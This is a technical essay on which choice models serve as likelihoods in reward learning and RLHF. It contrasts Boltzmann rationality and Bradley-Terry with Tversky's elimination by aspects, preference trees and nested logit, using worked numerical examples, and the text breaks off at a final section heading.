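# Aspect-based models of choice as likelihoods for learning rewards and values

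## What does a reward learner assume about how people choose?

Reward learning means inferring a reward function from human behaviour. This function gives every option or course of action a number, with higher numbers for better ones. Engineers want reward functions because they know how to train machines to score highly on them. They can write down the reward for chess as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They can't write one down for scrambling an egg, so they try to infer it from what people do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats the egg example from earlier work.

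Reward learning takes two main forms. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations, such as the routes that drivers take. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. Reward modelling starts from comparisons. An annotator reads two answers from a chatbot and marks the better one, and a neural network learns to score answers from many such comparisons. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

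In both cases the learner observes choices and seeks a reward, and it can't get from one to the other without an assumption about how they connect. That assumption is the likelihood: a formula for the probability of each choice, given each reward the person might have. Once there is a likelihood, Bayes' rule does the rest. Write r for a candidate reward, c for the option the person picked, and C for the set of options they picked from. Then

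P(r | c, C) = P(c | r, C) × P(r) / Z

where P(r) is the probability of r before the choice, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all the candidates add up to 1. Candidates that made the observed choice probable gain, and the others lose.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that many kinds of behaviour can be modelled as a choice from a set C. In a comparison, C contains the two options shown. In a demonstration, C contains every trajectory the person could have shown, though nobody lists them. When a person switches off a robot, C contains switching it off and letting it carry on. If the options aren't listed, the learner may be wrong about what the person could have done, and would then draw the wrong conclusion from what they did.

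### The Boltzmann formula

Researchers usually fill in the likelihood like this:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. This is Boltzmann rationality, after the Boltzmann distribution in physics. For behaviour that unfolds over many steps, the same formula often applies to single actions, with r replaced by the action's long-run value: the reward it brings now plus the reward it leads to.

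The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they pick at random. As β grows without limit they always pick the best option, so choosing c from C rules out any reward function that scores another option in C higher than c. In between, they sometimes make mistakes, but they are less likely to pick an option the further its reward falls below the best one.

To see how β affects the inference, suppose a person picks tea over coffee and the learner starts with two equally probable candidate rewards. The first gives tea one point more than coffee, and the second gives coffee one point more than tea. At β = 1, the choice of tea has probability 0.73 under the first candidate and 0.27 under the second, so the first candidate's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.73. At β = 5, it rises to 0.99. At β = 0, it stays at 0.5, because a person who picks at random reveals nothing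 about their reward.

Choices alone cannot separate β from the scale of the reward, since doubling one and halving the other leaves every choice probability unchanged. Most current Bayesian methods for inverse reinforcement learning require the designer to set β in advance, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Its experiments simulated demonstrators at four levels of β, from random to optimal, and trained the learner on each demonstrator four times, assuming a different one of the four values each time. Assuming a β slightly too low seemed to do less harm than assuming one too high.

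When C has only two members, a and b, the formula shrinks to

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(a) − r(b))))

Equivalently, the log odds of the choice (the logarithm of the probability of a divided by the probability of b) equal β times the difference in reward. With β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. In this model, people pick the better option 73% of the time when its reward is one point higher and 95% of the time when it is three points higher.

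This is still the standard assumption. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) calls the Boltzmann version the standard model of human decision-making in its field, and says that β is usually one constant for all annotators and all comparisons. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry objective as the most common one for reward models. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) accounts for differences between users by fitting a separate reward model to each of them, but all of those models are Bradley-Terry.

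Researchers who find the assumption too crude often keep the formula and adjust β. Horter and colleagues use a language model to estimate how likely each annotation is to reflect a cognitive bias, and lower β for those that probably do. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robotics paper, gives each feature of a trajectory its own β because a demonstrator may attend to some features and neglect others. Both are sensible changes to the model of human error, but each option still gets its own score, and the probabilities don't depend on whether two options resemble each other.

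### Why researchers use it

The oldest justification is an axiom from 1959, when the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities does not depend on which other options are available. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. If you pick tea twice as often as coffee when those are the only drinks, you should still do so when juice is also available.

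The formula follows in a few lines, provided that no option has probability zero. Take some option z as a yardstick and let v(a) be the odds of a against z. In the set {a, b, z}, the probability of a stands to that of b as v(a) stands to v(b), and by IIA the same ratio holds in every other set that contains them both. Probabilities add up to 1, so

P(a | C) = v(a) / Σ v(c′)

Since v is always positive, we can write it as exp(β r) for some r, which gives Boltzmann rationality. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* that economists use the same rule extensively under the name of the multinomial logit model. So if people's choices satisfy IIA, the likelihood must have this form. But we need a further assumption to conclude that r, which is just the logarithm of some odds, measures what the person wants.

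Jeon and colleagues give a different argument for the Boltzmann formula, based on maximum entropy. Suppose a person doesn't always find the best option, and their expected reward falls short of the best available by ε. Many probability distributions meet that condition. Under the principle of maximum entropy, we choose the most spread-out of these, to avoid assuming anything we don't know. We find it by maximising −Σ p log p subject to the condition on expected reward, with β as the multiplier on that condition. Setting the derivative to zero makes log p equal to βr plus a constant, which is the Boltzmann formula. A larger ε means a smaller β. With two options worth 1 and 0 and a shortfall of 0.1, the person picks the better one 90% of the time, and β is the logarithm of 9, about 2.2.

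The argument shows less than it seems to, because it fixes β for only one set of options at a time. If we add a third option, also worth 0, and keep the shortfall at 0.1, the best option still gets 90%, but the other two now get 5% each. The odds of the best option over the original alternative double from 9:1 to 18:1, which violates IIA, and β rises to about 2.9. To restore IIA, we have to assume that β stays the same from one set to the next, and maximum entropy gives no reason for that. Jeon and colleagues also take the word "satisficing" from Herbert Simon but use it loosely. Simon's satisficer accepts an option that clears a threshold, while the person in the derivation only does acceptably well on average.

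Then there is ease of fitting, which I suspect does most of the work in practice.

Economists derive the formula by assuming that a person maximises reward plus a random shock, drawn separately for each option. If the shocks follow the extreme value (or Gumbel) distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities take exactly the Boltzmann form. Normally distributed shocks give no such closed formula and require a lot of numerical approximation. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that the extreme value assumption is restrictive and that its appeal is that it needs less computation.

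For comparisons the saving is larger still. Training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it: for each pair, the training procedure lowers

−log P(winner over loser)

by nudging the winner's score up and the loser's down. Demonstrations are harder, because the sum in the denominator then runs over every possible trajectory, and researchers have to approximate it. Even there the method has had real successes. Rawat and Rust report that an early maximum-entropy model of Pittsburgh taxi drivers correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in data held back from training.

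The formula predicts well and takes little compute, so it is reasonable to try first. That doesn't show that people choose this way, and few of its users think they do. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating Bradley-Terry as a local approximation, not as a claim that human values are literally a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions, including transitive preferences and a single scalar reward, and notes that they often fail in practice. An approximation can still be serviceable if its errors follow no pattern. But Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) worry in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people depart from the optimum systematically, which adding noise to the model does not capture.

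### Debreu's records

In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu raised an objection to Luce's axiom that still stands. Suppose a person is choosing between two records, a Debussy quartet and Beethoven's eighth symphony, and values them equally. The formula gives each a probability of 1/2, which seems right. Then the shop adds a second recording of the symphony under a different conductor, and the person doesn't care who conducts. All three records have the same reward, so the formula gives each a probability of 1/3. The total probability of choosing Beethoven rises from 1/2 to 2/3 just because the shop stocks the symphony twice. With nine recordings of the symphony, the probability of choosing the Debussy would fall to 1/10.

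One expects the Debussy to keep its 1/2 and the two Beethoven recordings to share the rest, 1/4 each. Adding the third option would then change the ratio of the Debussy to the first Beethoven recording from 1:1 to 2:1, which IIA rules out. Changing β doesn't help, since equal rewards give equal probabilities at every β. Changing the rewards doesn't help either, because if every pair splits evenly, all three values must be equal, and so must the three probabilities. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, give the same example with two buses and a train, and observe that no Luce rule can produce the pattern or even approximate it. A learner that keeps the formula has to misjudge some reward to account for the Debussy's extra sales.

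Removing duplicate options beforehand would make the formula work again, but what counts as a duplicate depends on the person. Someone who cares a great deal about conductors has three different records to choose from. Gul and colleagues conclude that duplicates are defined by the person's choices and can't be identified from the objects. The learner would therefore need to know part of what the person cares about before it could start learning what they care about.

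The same assumption also constrains pairwise choices, which reward models mostly train on, even though a pair has no third option to interfere. If people pick a over b by 3 to 1 and b over c by 3 to 1, Bradley-Terry requires them to pick a over c by 9 to 1, regardless of how much a and c have in common. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), which trains reward models for generated images, explicitly assumes that preference depends on the individual qualities of the two images and not on any interaction between them. This assumption also lets the trained model score an image by itself. Learning from demonstrations doesn't avoid the problem of other options, because C may contain thousands of routes that differ by one side street.

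### Trade-offs and cutoffs

Another consequence of the formula concerns the qualities of a single option. Choice is compensatory when a strength can make up for a weakness, and noncompensatory when it can't. The entry *elimination by aspects* on the website BehavioralEconomics.com describes a traveller who first drops every hotel with fewer than three stars, then narrows down the rest by walking distance from the beach, and then looks at guest reviews. Someone who weighed everything together might well choose a two-star hotel right on the beach with glowing reviews. The traveller in the example rejects that hotel before considering its location or reviews, so neither can make up for its low star rating.

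A Boltzmann learner typically adds up the qualities of each hotel into one reward, so it has to assign a finite penalty to the missing star. With a very large penalty, it can imitate the cutoff over the hotels it has seen, but it will still predict that a good enough location makes up for the missing star.

Amos Tversky's 1972 model, elimination by aspects, describes the traveller's kind of choice. A person repeatedly picks an aspect (a feature that an option has or lacks, such as "at least three stars") and discards every option that lacks it. Aspects with more weight are more likely to be picked. The multinomial logit model is a special case, as Kohli and Jedidi (2015) note, so a learner that adopted elimination by aspects would relax the usual assumption without ruling it out. Could such a model serve as the likelihood in reward learning? Where would the aspects come from, since the learner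 isn't given a list of them? And if people do choose by discarding options, is what the learner recovers from their choices still a reward?

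## How does elimination by aspects produce choice probabilities?

Tversky's elimination by aspects starts from a list of features instead of the score that Boltzmann rationality uses. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions*, give the example of a diner who drops the dishes that cost too much, then the ones with meat, then the ones without pasta, and orders mushroom ravioli. On another evening the same diner might think of fish first and order something else. The model's choice probabilities come from this variation in which feature the diner thinks of first.

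The model needs a set of aspects for each option and a positive weight for each aspect. An aspect can be a plain property, such as containing pasta, or a cutoff on a scale, such as costing under 15 dollars. One choice then goes like this:

1. Ignore every aspect that all the remaining options have, and every aspect that none of them has, since these can't separate the options.
2. Draw one of the other aspects, with probability proportional to its weight.
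3. Discard the options that lack it.
4. If one option is left, choose it. If more are left, go back to step 1.

Each round removes at least one option, so a choice from ten options takes at most nine rounds. The procedure can't narrow the choice further if the remaining options all have the same aspects. In that case, Tomlinson and Benson let the person pick any of them with equal probability. Kohli and Jedidi avoid the problem by assuming that no two options have the same aspects.

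Popular accounts tend to leave out step 2. According to the BehavioralEconomics.com entry *elimination by aspects*, people start with the most important feature. In Tversky's model, the heaviest aspect is the most likely to come first, but it doesn't always. If "three stars or more" has weight 6, "close to the beach" has weight 4 and nothing else matters, the traveller starts with the stars 60% of the time. This randomness matters for a likelihood because a person who always started with the heaviest aspect would make the same choice every time (ties aside), and any other choice would have probability zero.

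### The recursive formula

Write w_k for the weight of aspect k, and C_k for the options in C that have it. The probability of choosing x from C is

P(x | C) = Σ w_k P(x | C_k) / Σ w_k

The upper sum runs over the aspects of x, and the lower sum over the aspects of all the options in C. Both leave out any aspect that every option in C has. Each term in the upper sum, divided by the lower sum, is the probability that the person first draws a particular aspect k of x and then chooses x from the smaller set C_k. The same formula gives P(x | C_k), and so on down to sets with one member, where the probability is 1. If all the options have the same aspects, the lower sum is zero and the equal-probability rule applies.

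Leaving out the aspects common to all the options doesn't change the choice probabilities. Suppose we kept one, with weight s. Drawing it would remove nothing, so the person would have to draw again from the same set. If N and D are the numerator and denominator without it, P(x | C) would equal (N + s P(x | C)) / (D + s), and solving for P(x | C) gives N/D again.

In an invented example, an annotator is choosing between three chatbot answers. Answer A is short, an aspect with weight 12. B and C are longer, but both explain their steps, an aspect with weight 9. B also has a diagram, with weight 2, and C has a reference, with weight 1. The weights add up to 24.

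A wins only if the annotator draws "short" first, which has probability 12/24, or 1/2. B can win in two ways. The annotator may draw the diagram first, with probability 2/24, which removes both rivals. Or the annotator may draw "explains its steps" first, with probability 9/24, which removes only A. Only the diagram and the reference then count between B and C, and B wins with probability 2/3. B's total probability is therefore 2/24 + 9/24 × 2/3, or 1/3. The same calculation for C gives 1/24 + 9/24 × 1/3, or 1/6.

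| Answers on offer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12/23 (0.52) | 11/23 (0.48) | |
| A and C | 12/22 (0.55) | | 10/22 (0.45) |
| B and C | | 2/3 (0.67) | 1/3 (0.33) |
| All three | 1/2 (0.50) | 1/3 (0.33) | 1/6 (0.17) |

Removing C from the full set raises B's probability from 0.33 to 0.48, but A's only from 0.50 to 0.52. B gets about 87% of C's share because an annotator who wanted the steps explained can still get that from B. Boltzmann rationality would keep the ratio of A to B at 3:2 and predict a probability of 0.60 for A.

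### The records again

Debreu's customer was choosing between a Debussy quartet and two recordings of a Beethoven symphony. Kohli and Jedidi solve the problem with four aspects: being the Beethoven symphony (weight w₁), being the Debussy (w₂), and whatever is peculiar to each of the two Beethoven recordings (w₃ and w₄). The Debussy survives only if the customer draws its aspect first, so its probability is

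w₂ / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)

The two Beethoven recordings divide the remaining probability in the ratio w₃ : w₄. For a customer who doesn't care who conducts, w₃ and w₄ should be equal and shrink towards zero, so the Debussy's probability approaches w₂ / (w₁ + w₂). If the customer likes the two pieces equally, this limit is 1/2, and the probability of each Beethoven recording approaches 1/4.

The same model can describe a customer who does care about conductors, with different weights. Suppose each record has a total weight of 10. If half of each Beethoven record's weight lies in the symphony and half in the recording, the customer chooses the Debussy with probability 10/25, or 40%. If all of it lies in the recording, the probability is 1/3, as under Boltzmann rationality. So the learner doesn't have to remove duplicates in advance, but it does have to find out how the weight divides between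 symphony and recording. Here it needs choices from all three records to do that, because both of these customers would split evenly between any two.

In this model, adding an option can even reverse which of two others is more likely to be chosen. Suppose the symphony has weight 11, the Debussy has weight 10, and the aspects unique to each recording have almost no weight. When the shop stocks one Beethoven recording, that recording outsells the Debussy by 52% to 48%. When the shop adds the other recording, the Debussy keeps its 48% and each Beethoven recording gets 26%. Kohli and Jedidi call this a violation of order independence, a much weaker requirement than IIA because it fixes only which of two options is more likely, not the ratio of their probabilities. A model that gives every option a fixed score, and always gives higher scores higher probabilities, cannot produce this reversal,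 so changing the shape of the Boltzmann formula would not be enough.

### Choices between two options

A choice from a pair takes only one draw. Write w(i not j) for the combined weight of the aspects that i has and j lacks. Then

p(i over j) = w(i not j) / (w(i not j) + w(j not i))

The psychologist Frank Restle published this formula in 1961. Görür, Jäkel and Rasmussen (2006) point out in *A Choice Model with Infinitely Many Latent Features* that elimination by aspects reduces to it when there are only two options. Aspects that the two options share do not affect the choice probabilities.

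If the two options share no aspects, the formula becomes W_i / (W_i + W_j), where W is the total weight of an option's aspects. This is the Bradley-Terry model with log W as the reward. Tomlinson and Benson prove the same for larger sets by giving each option a single aspect of its own, with weight exp(r), where r is the option's reward. The first aspect drawn then determines the choice, and the probabilities are those of Boltzmann rationality with β = 1.

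At the other extreme, i may have every aspect that j has and at least one more. Then w(j not i) is zero, and i is always chosen, however small the extra aspect's weight. In Tversky's example, someone is equally happy to go to Paris or Rome, and a travel agent offers the same Paris trip with a small cash bonus. The person would always choose Paris with the bonus over Paris without it, but the bonus hardly affects the choice between Paris and Rome. If the bonus has a hundredth of a trip's weight, as Görür and colleagues assume, the person chooses Paris with the bonus over Rome with probability 1.01/2.01, about 50.2%.

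Bradley-Terry can't produce this pattern. If people choose Paris and Rome equally often when neither trip includes the bonus, the two trips have the same score, so the trip with the bonus must beat both with the same probability. The bonus therefore either barely matters even between two otherwise identical trips, or also decides the choice between cities.

Predicting choices between nested options with certainty is a little too strong for real data, since people sometimes press the wrong button. Görür and colleagues allow for this with a lapse rate, under which the person picks at random in 1% of choices. Without a lapse rate, one slip between two nested options would give the whole data set zero probability under the model.

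### Total weight and overlap

Restle's formula has a second form that separates how good two options are from how much they overlap. Let s be the weight of what i and j share. Then W_i = w(i not j) + s and W_j = w(j not i) + s, so subtracting one from the other removes s:

W_i − W_j = w(i not j) − w(j not i)

Write D for the weight of the unshared aspects, w(i not j) + w(j not i). Taking 1/2 from Restle's formula gives

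p(i over j) − 1/2 = (W_i − W_j) / 2D

The option with more total weight wins more than half the time, and for a given lead it wins more often when the two options' unshared aspects weigh less. In the chatbot example, the total weights are 12 for A, 11 for B and 10 for C. A leads B by one point and wins 52% of the time, because their unshared aspects weigh 23. B also leads C by one point but wins 67% of the time, because their unshared aspects weigh only 3. A Bradley-Terry learner would estimate a much larger gap between B and C than between A and B.

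The identity also limits the sense in which the model is noncompensatory. In a single choice, nothing makes up for a missing aspect. If the annotator draws "short", B is eliminated, whatever its other aspects. Over many choices, though, the weights add up, so a strength can make up for a weakness in the choice frequencies. If B's diagram had weight 4 instead of 2, B's total would be 13 and the annotator would choose B over A more than half the time. This does not settle whether total weight counts as a utility.

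In larger sets, the option with the most total weight is not always chosen most often. When the symphony had a weight of 11, each Beethoven recording had more total weight than the Debussy but sold about half as often as it did once the shop stocked all three.

Economists know the pairwise formula as a member of a larger family. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study models of the form

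p(i over j) = F((u(i) − u(j)) / d(i, j))

Here u is a utility, d is a distance between the options, and F is an increasing function with F(x) = 1 − F(−x). Elimination by aspects belongs to the family: u is the total weight of an option's aspects, d is the total weight of the aspects that only one of the two options has, and F(x) = 1/2 + x/2. The probit model with correlated errors also belongs, with d as the standard deviation of the difference between two normally distributed utilities. In the Bradley-Terry model, d is the same for every pair and F is the logistic function.

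He and Natenzon prove that a set of pairwise probabilities fits this form if and only if it satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity. Suppose people choose i over j at least half the time, and j over k at least half the time. Weak transitivity requires only that they choose i over k at least half the time. Strong transitivity requires the probability of choosing i over k to be at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities. Moderate transitivity requires that probability to exceed the smaller of the other two, unless all three are equal.

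Under elimination by aspects, i's lead over k in total weight is the sum of i's lead over j and j's lead over k. The unshared weight between i and k is at most the sum of the other two unshared weights, because any aspect that separates i from k must also separate j from one of them. So the ratio of lead to unshared weight for i and k is at least as large as the smaller of the other two ratios.

The chatbot answers show the difference between moderate and strong transitivity. A beats B with probability 0.52, B beats C with probability 0.67, and A beats C with probability 0.55. The last probability is above the smaller of the first two, which satisfies moderate transitivity, but below the larger, which breaks strong transitivity. Bradley-Terry would multiply the odds of the first two, 12:11 and 2:1, and predict a probability of 0.69 for A over C.

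People's choices also seem to violate strong transitivity. He and Natenzon describe a 1969 experiment in which Tversky and Russo showed pairs of rectangles to prison inmates in Michigan and asked which had the larger area. Two rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and the inmates chose each of them half the time. A third was slightly larger than both. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% against the other. Strong transitivity would require them to pick it at least 85% of the time in both comparisons.

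He and Natenzon find the same pattern in students' choices between lotteries and in female frogs' choices between mating calls. These results count against Bradley-Terry, which implies strong transitivity, but they don't favour elimination over correlated probit, which permits the same pattern. Judging areas also isn't quite the same as having a preference.

Moderate transitivity is still demanding. With five options, it permits fewer than one in 17 of the rankings of pairwise probabilities that weak transitivity permits. But different combinations of u, d and F can produce the same pairwise choices, and He and Natenzon show that those choices fix the order of the utilities and only some comparisons between distances. A is the best of the three answers, but B beats C more often than A does, so B must be closer to C than A is. The learner can't tell how much better A is than B without assuming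 a particular formula.

### Where the randomness comes from

Economists derive the Boltzmann formula from a random utility model, in which the person maximises reward plus an extreme value shock. Tversky proved that elimination by aspects is also a random utility model, but he didn't say what the random utilities were. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) specify them in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*.

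The economist Daniel McFadden gave a partial answer in 1981, when he noted that the draw in each round has the Boltzmann form. If we write the weight of aspect k as exp(v_k), drawing an aspect in proportion to its weight is the same as adding an extreme value shock to each v_k and taking the aspect with the highest sum. Drawing new shocks in every round gives the full model. Kohli and Jedidi reject this reading because it lets a low price be the least important aspect to a person in one round of a decision and the most important in the next. This reading also conflicts with Tversky's view that a person's state of mind fixes the choice at any one moment, and that the probabilities reflect changes in that state from one occasion to another.

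Kohli and Jedidi therefore allow only one shock per aspect for the whole decision. The person ranks the aspects from highest sum to lowest and considers them in that order. At each aspect, they discard the options that lack it, skipping any aspect that all or none of the remaining options have. This is a lexicographic rule with a random order of aspects. Kohli and Jedidi prove that its choice probabilities are identical to those of elimination by aspects.

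The result of the first round doesn't affect the odds in the next, even though the shocks stay fixed from round to round. To see why, suppose each aspect has an alarm clock that rings at a random moment, with a chance per second proportional to the aspect's weight, and the chooser uses the aspects in the order their clocks ring. If a clock hasn't rung yet, its chance of ringing in the next second doesn't depend on how long it has been running. So if "explains its steps" rings first, the diagram's clock still has a 2/3 chance of ringing before the reference's, just as if both had started at that moment. The clocks are Kohli and Jedidi's random utilities in another form. If u_k is log w_k plus an extreme value shock, then exp(−u_k) has the distribution of a ringing time, and the aspect with the highest utility rings first.

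The chatbot example has four aspects, which can come in 24 orders. A wins in the six orders that begin with "short". B wins in the six that begin with its diagram, and in the three where "explains its steps" comes first and the diagram comes before the reference. C wins in the other nine. B and C have different probabilities of winning, even though each wins in nine orders, because the orders are not equally likely. The probabilities of B's nine orders add up to 1/3, which matches the result from the recursion.

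On each occasion, the person chooses the option with the highest utility. Kohli and Jedidi calculate this utility by giving an option 1/2 if it has the first aspect on the list, 1/4 if it has the second, 1/8 if it has the third, and so on, then adding up the points. If the order is steps, short, diagram, reference, then B scores 1/2 + 1/8, C scores 1/2 + 1/16 and A scores 1/4. Since 1/2 is more than all the later fractions put together, no combination of later aspects can outweigh the first. The fractions encode only the order of the aspects. Any other numbers that decreased fast enough would give the same choices, so the fractions don't measure how much more the annotator wants an explanation than a diagram.

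Boltzmann rationality attaches an independent shock to each option, while elimination by aspects attaches one to each aspect, so a shock to a shared aspect affects every option that has it. When the customer is in the mood for Beethoven, for example, both recordings become more attractive. Luce's axiom then applies to aspects rather than options, meaning that the odds of drawing one aspect before another don't depend on which other aspects are available.

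Debreu's objection does not apply to duplicate aspects. Suppose a designer lists "Beethoven" and "written by the composer of *Fidelio*" as separate aspects. Drawing either one removes the same options and makes the other irrelevant, so the choice probabilities depend only on their combined weight, not on how the designer divides it between them.

The theorem can't show that people keep one order in mind throughout a decision. New shocks in every round would produce the same choice probabilities, so researchers can't distinguish the two processes using data on single choices, however much they collect. They would need more than one response from the same moment, such as a full ranking of the options.

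### What the model rules out

Elimination by aspects satisfies regularity, meaning that adding an option can never raise the probability of choosing one that was already there. This holds because the order of aspects ranks all the options on each occasion. Suppose the annotator's order of aspects ranks B above both A and C on some occasion. The same order would still rank B above A if C were missing. So B is chosen from the pair on every occasion when it would be chosen from all three, and perhaps on others too. McCausland and Marley (2024), in *On the Multiplicative Inequality*, credit the original proofs of regularity and moderate transitivity to Tversky's companion paper, *Choice by elimination* (1972).

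In 1982, Huber, Payne and Puto documented a violation of regularity. If a shop adds a product that is clearly worse than one it already sells, people may choose that existing product more often. Elimination by aspects cannot reproduce this increase with any setting of the aspect weights.

Regularity puts an upper limit on an option's probability in a large set. Elimination by aspects also implies a lower limit, which Sattath and Tversky published in 1976 under the name of the multiplicative inequality. If S and T are two sets that both contain x, then

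P(x | S ∪ T) ≥ P(x | S) × P(x | T)

In words, the person is at least as likely to choose x from S and T combined as to choose it from both S and T in two independent choices. For answer B, S contains A and B, and T contains B and C. The lower limit is 11/23 × 2/3, about 0.32, and regularity sets an upper limit of 0.48. The model gives B a probability of 0.33, close to the lower limit.

McCausland and Marley retell a case, first published by Corbin and Marley in 1974, in which a sensible person breaks the inequality. A researcher has one position to fill and three candidates, x, y and z. The position is equally likely to be for a graduate student or a research assistant. From best to worst, the researcher ranks them x, y, z as students and z, y, x as assistants. If the choice is between y and one other candidate, y gets the job half the time. The inequality then requires y to get it at least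 a quarter of the time when all three apply, but y never does, because x is always preferred as a student and z as an assistant.

The researcher maximises a utility on each occasion, so random utility models in general allow this behaviour, but elimination by aspects does not. The case suggests that elimination by aspects will have trouble with compromise candidates, which come second on every criterion. McCausland, Marley and their colleagues also tested the inequality on individuals' choices, and the evidence for or against it varied a lot between people.

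The inequality is little help if the data consist only of pairwise comparisons. McCausland and Marley prove that any pairwise probabilities, even cyclic ones, can be combined with some probabilities for larger menus that satisfy the inequality. Moderate transitivity does constrain pairwise probabilities, but it isn't sufficient for elimination by aspects. He and Natenzon construct moderately transitive pairwise probabilities for six options that no random utility model, including elimination by aspects, can produce.

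## What does a preference tree assume, and when does it equal a nested logit model?

If any group of options can share an aspect, elimination by aspects soon becomes unmanageable as options are added. Aspects that belong to exactly the same options act as one, so the full model needs a weight for every possible group except the empty group and the full set. For n options, that is 2ⁿ − 2 weights, or 6 for three options, 1,022 for ten, and over a million for twenty. In 1979 Tversky and Shmuel Sattath proposed a restriction that reduces the number to at most 2n − 2, or 18 for ten options, as Hauser (1986) explains in *Agendas and Consumer Choice*.

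A preference tree assumes that the aspects form a tree. Each option is a path from the root to a leaf and has exactly the aspects on that path. Two options share only the aspects that come before their paths divide. In Hauser's example, a Honda Civic and a Honda Accord share "Japanese" and "Honda", a Civic and a Toyota Corolla share only "Japanese", and a Civic and a Chevrolet share no aspects.

The three chatbot answers already form a tree. "Short" (weight 12) leads to A. "Explains its steps" (weight 9) leads to a fork, where the diagram (weight 2) leads to B and the reference (weight 1) leads to C.

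A tree restricts pairwise choices too. If two options share a branch, the odds between them in a direct comparison must be at least as far from even as the ratio of their odds against an option on another branch. Tversky and Sattath called this the trinary condition. For example, the annotator chooses B over C by 2 to 1. Against A, the odds are 11:12 for B and 10:12 for C, so B's odds are only 1.1 times C's. Bradley-Terry would make the two ratios equal. According to *On the equivalence between elimination-by-aspects and generalised extreme value models* (Batley and Daly, 2006), Tversky and Sattath claimed that any pairwise probabilities can come from a tree if they satisfy the trinary condition and a similar condition on four options.

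### Choosing one branch at a time

The tree also makes the probabilities much easier to calculate. In Tversky and Sattath's hierarchical elimination model, a person starts at the root and picks a branch with probability proportional to the total weight of that branch and all the branches beyond it. They repeat this at each fork until they reach a leaf.

For the annotator, A's branch weighs 12 and the other branch weighs 9 + 2 + 1, also 12, so the annotator chooses A half the time. On the other branch, the annotator chooses between the diagram and the reference, and picks B 2/3 of the time. The probabilities are therefore 1/2 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/6 for C, the same as those from the elimination recursion.

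Tversky and Sattath proved that the two procedures agree on every tree, and the example shows why. Suppose the annotator's first draw falls on the branch that holds B and C. If it is "explains its steps", the next useful draw is the diagram or the reference, with odds of 2 to 1. Otherwise, the first draw is itself the diagram or the reference, again with odds of 2 to 1. So B's chance within the branch is 2/3 either way, and the branch's chance depends only on its combined weight. The same argument works at every fork.

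The two procedures still describe different ways of deciding, although choice frequencies can't distinguish them. Under elimination by aspects, the annotator can notice the diagram and choose B without considering whether the answers explain their steps. Under hierarchical elimination, they always settle that question first. Tversky and Sattath thought random access more likely for restaurants and films, and a fixed sequence more likely for travel, where people may decide between train and plane before they look at a timetable.

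But an interface that makes people choose in stages may change the result. Hauser assumes that people pick a group as often as they would have picked one of its members from the full set, and then choose within the group. If the annotator must first choose between A and the pair {B, C}, nothing changes, because the stages follow the tree. If they must first choose between C and the pair {A, B}, they pick the pair 5/6 of the time and then pick B from it 11/23 of the time. B's probability rises from 0.33 to 0.40, and A's falls from 0.50 to 0.43. B gains because the annotator now compares it with A, which it nearly matches, and C no longer draws choices away from it. Only choices that satisfy Luce's axiom stay the same under every grouping of this kind.

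### The nested logit model

Economists had their own remedy for Debreu's problem. In the nested logit model, each option has a fixed utility V plus a random shock, as in Boltzmann rationality, but options in the same group, or nest, have correlated shocks. A number λ between 0 and 1 governs the correlation in each nest. The probability of choosing option i is the probability of its nest m multiplied by its probability within the nest:

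P(m) = (Σ exp(V_h / λ_m))^λ_m / (the sum of the same expression over all nests)

P(i | m) = exp(V_i / λ_m) / Σ exp(V_h / λ_m)

Both sums of exponentials run over the options h in nest m. When λ = 1 in every nest, the formula reduces to Boltzmann rationality. As λ approaches 0, the options within a nest become duplicates. Two equally good recordings of the Beethoven symphony then attract as many customers together as one would alone, which is the result Debreu wanted.

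In both preference trees and nested logit models, the chooser picks a branch and then an option within it. Batley and Daly (2006) gave a translation between the two models for three options, arguing against Tversky and Sattath's claim that the models did not coincide. Kohli and Jedidi (2017), in *Relation Between EBA and Nested Logit Models*, extended the translation to trees with any number of levels.

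With two levels it goes as follows. Let w_i be the weight of the aspect unique to option i, J_m the sum of these weights in nest m, and s_m the weight that the whole nest shares. The tree gives nest m a probability proportional to s_m + J_m, and option i a probability of w_i / J_m within the nest. Setting

V_i = λ_m log w_i

makes the choices within each nest agree. The choices between nests also agree if

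s_m + J_m = K × J_m^λ_m

for some constant K that is the same in every nest. To go from a tree to a nested logit model, we solve this for λ_m. To go back, we solve it for s_m. K can take any value that keeps the shared weights positive and every λ above 0 and no higher than 1. Deeper trees repeat the step at each level.

In the chatbot example, J is 3 and s is 9 for the nest that holds B and C, so 12 = K × 3^λ. If K = 6, λ is about 0.63. If K = 4, λ is 1, which is Boltzmann rationality with exp(V) in the ratio 3:2:1. Every λ in the permitted range satisfies the equation for some K.

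The translation has this freedom because it only has to match the choice probabilities for one menu of three options, which contain just two independent numbers. A tree with weights of 8 for the diagram, 4 for the reference and 0 for explaining the steps would reproduce those probabilities as well as the original weights do, so choices from the full menu alone can't determine how much B and C have in common.

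### Where the equivalence stops

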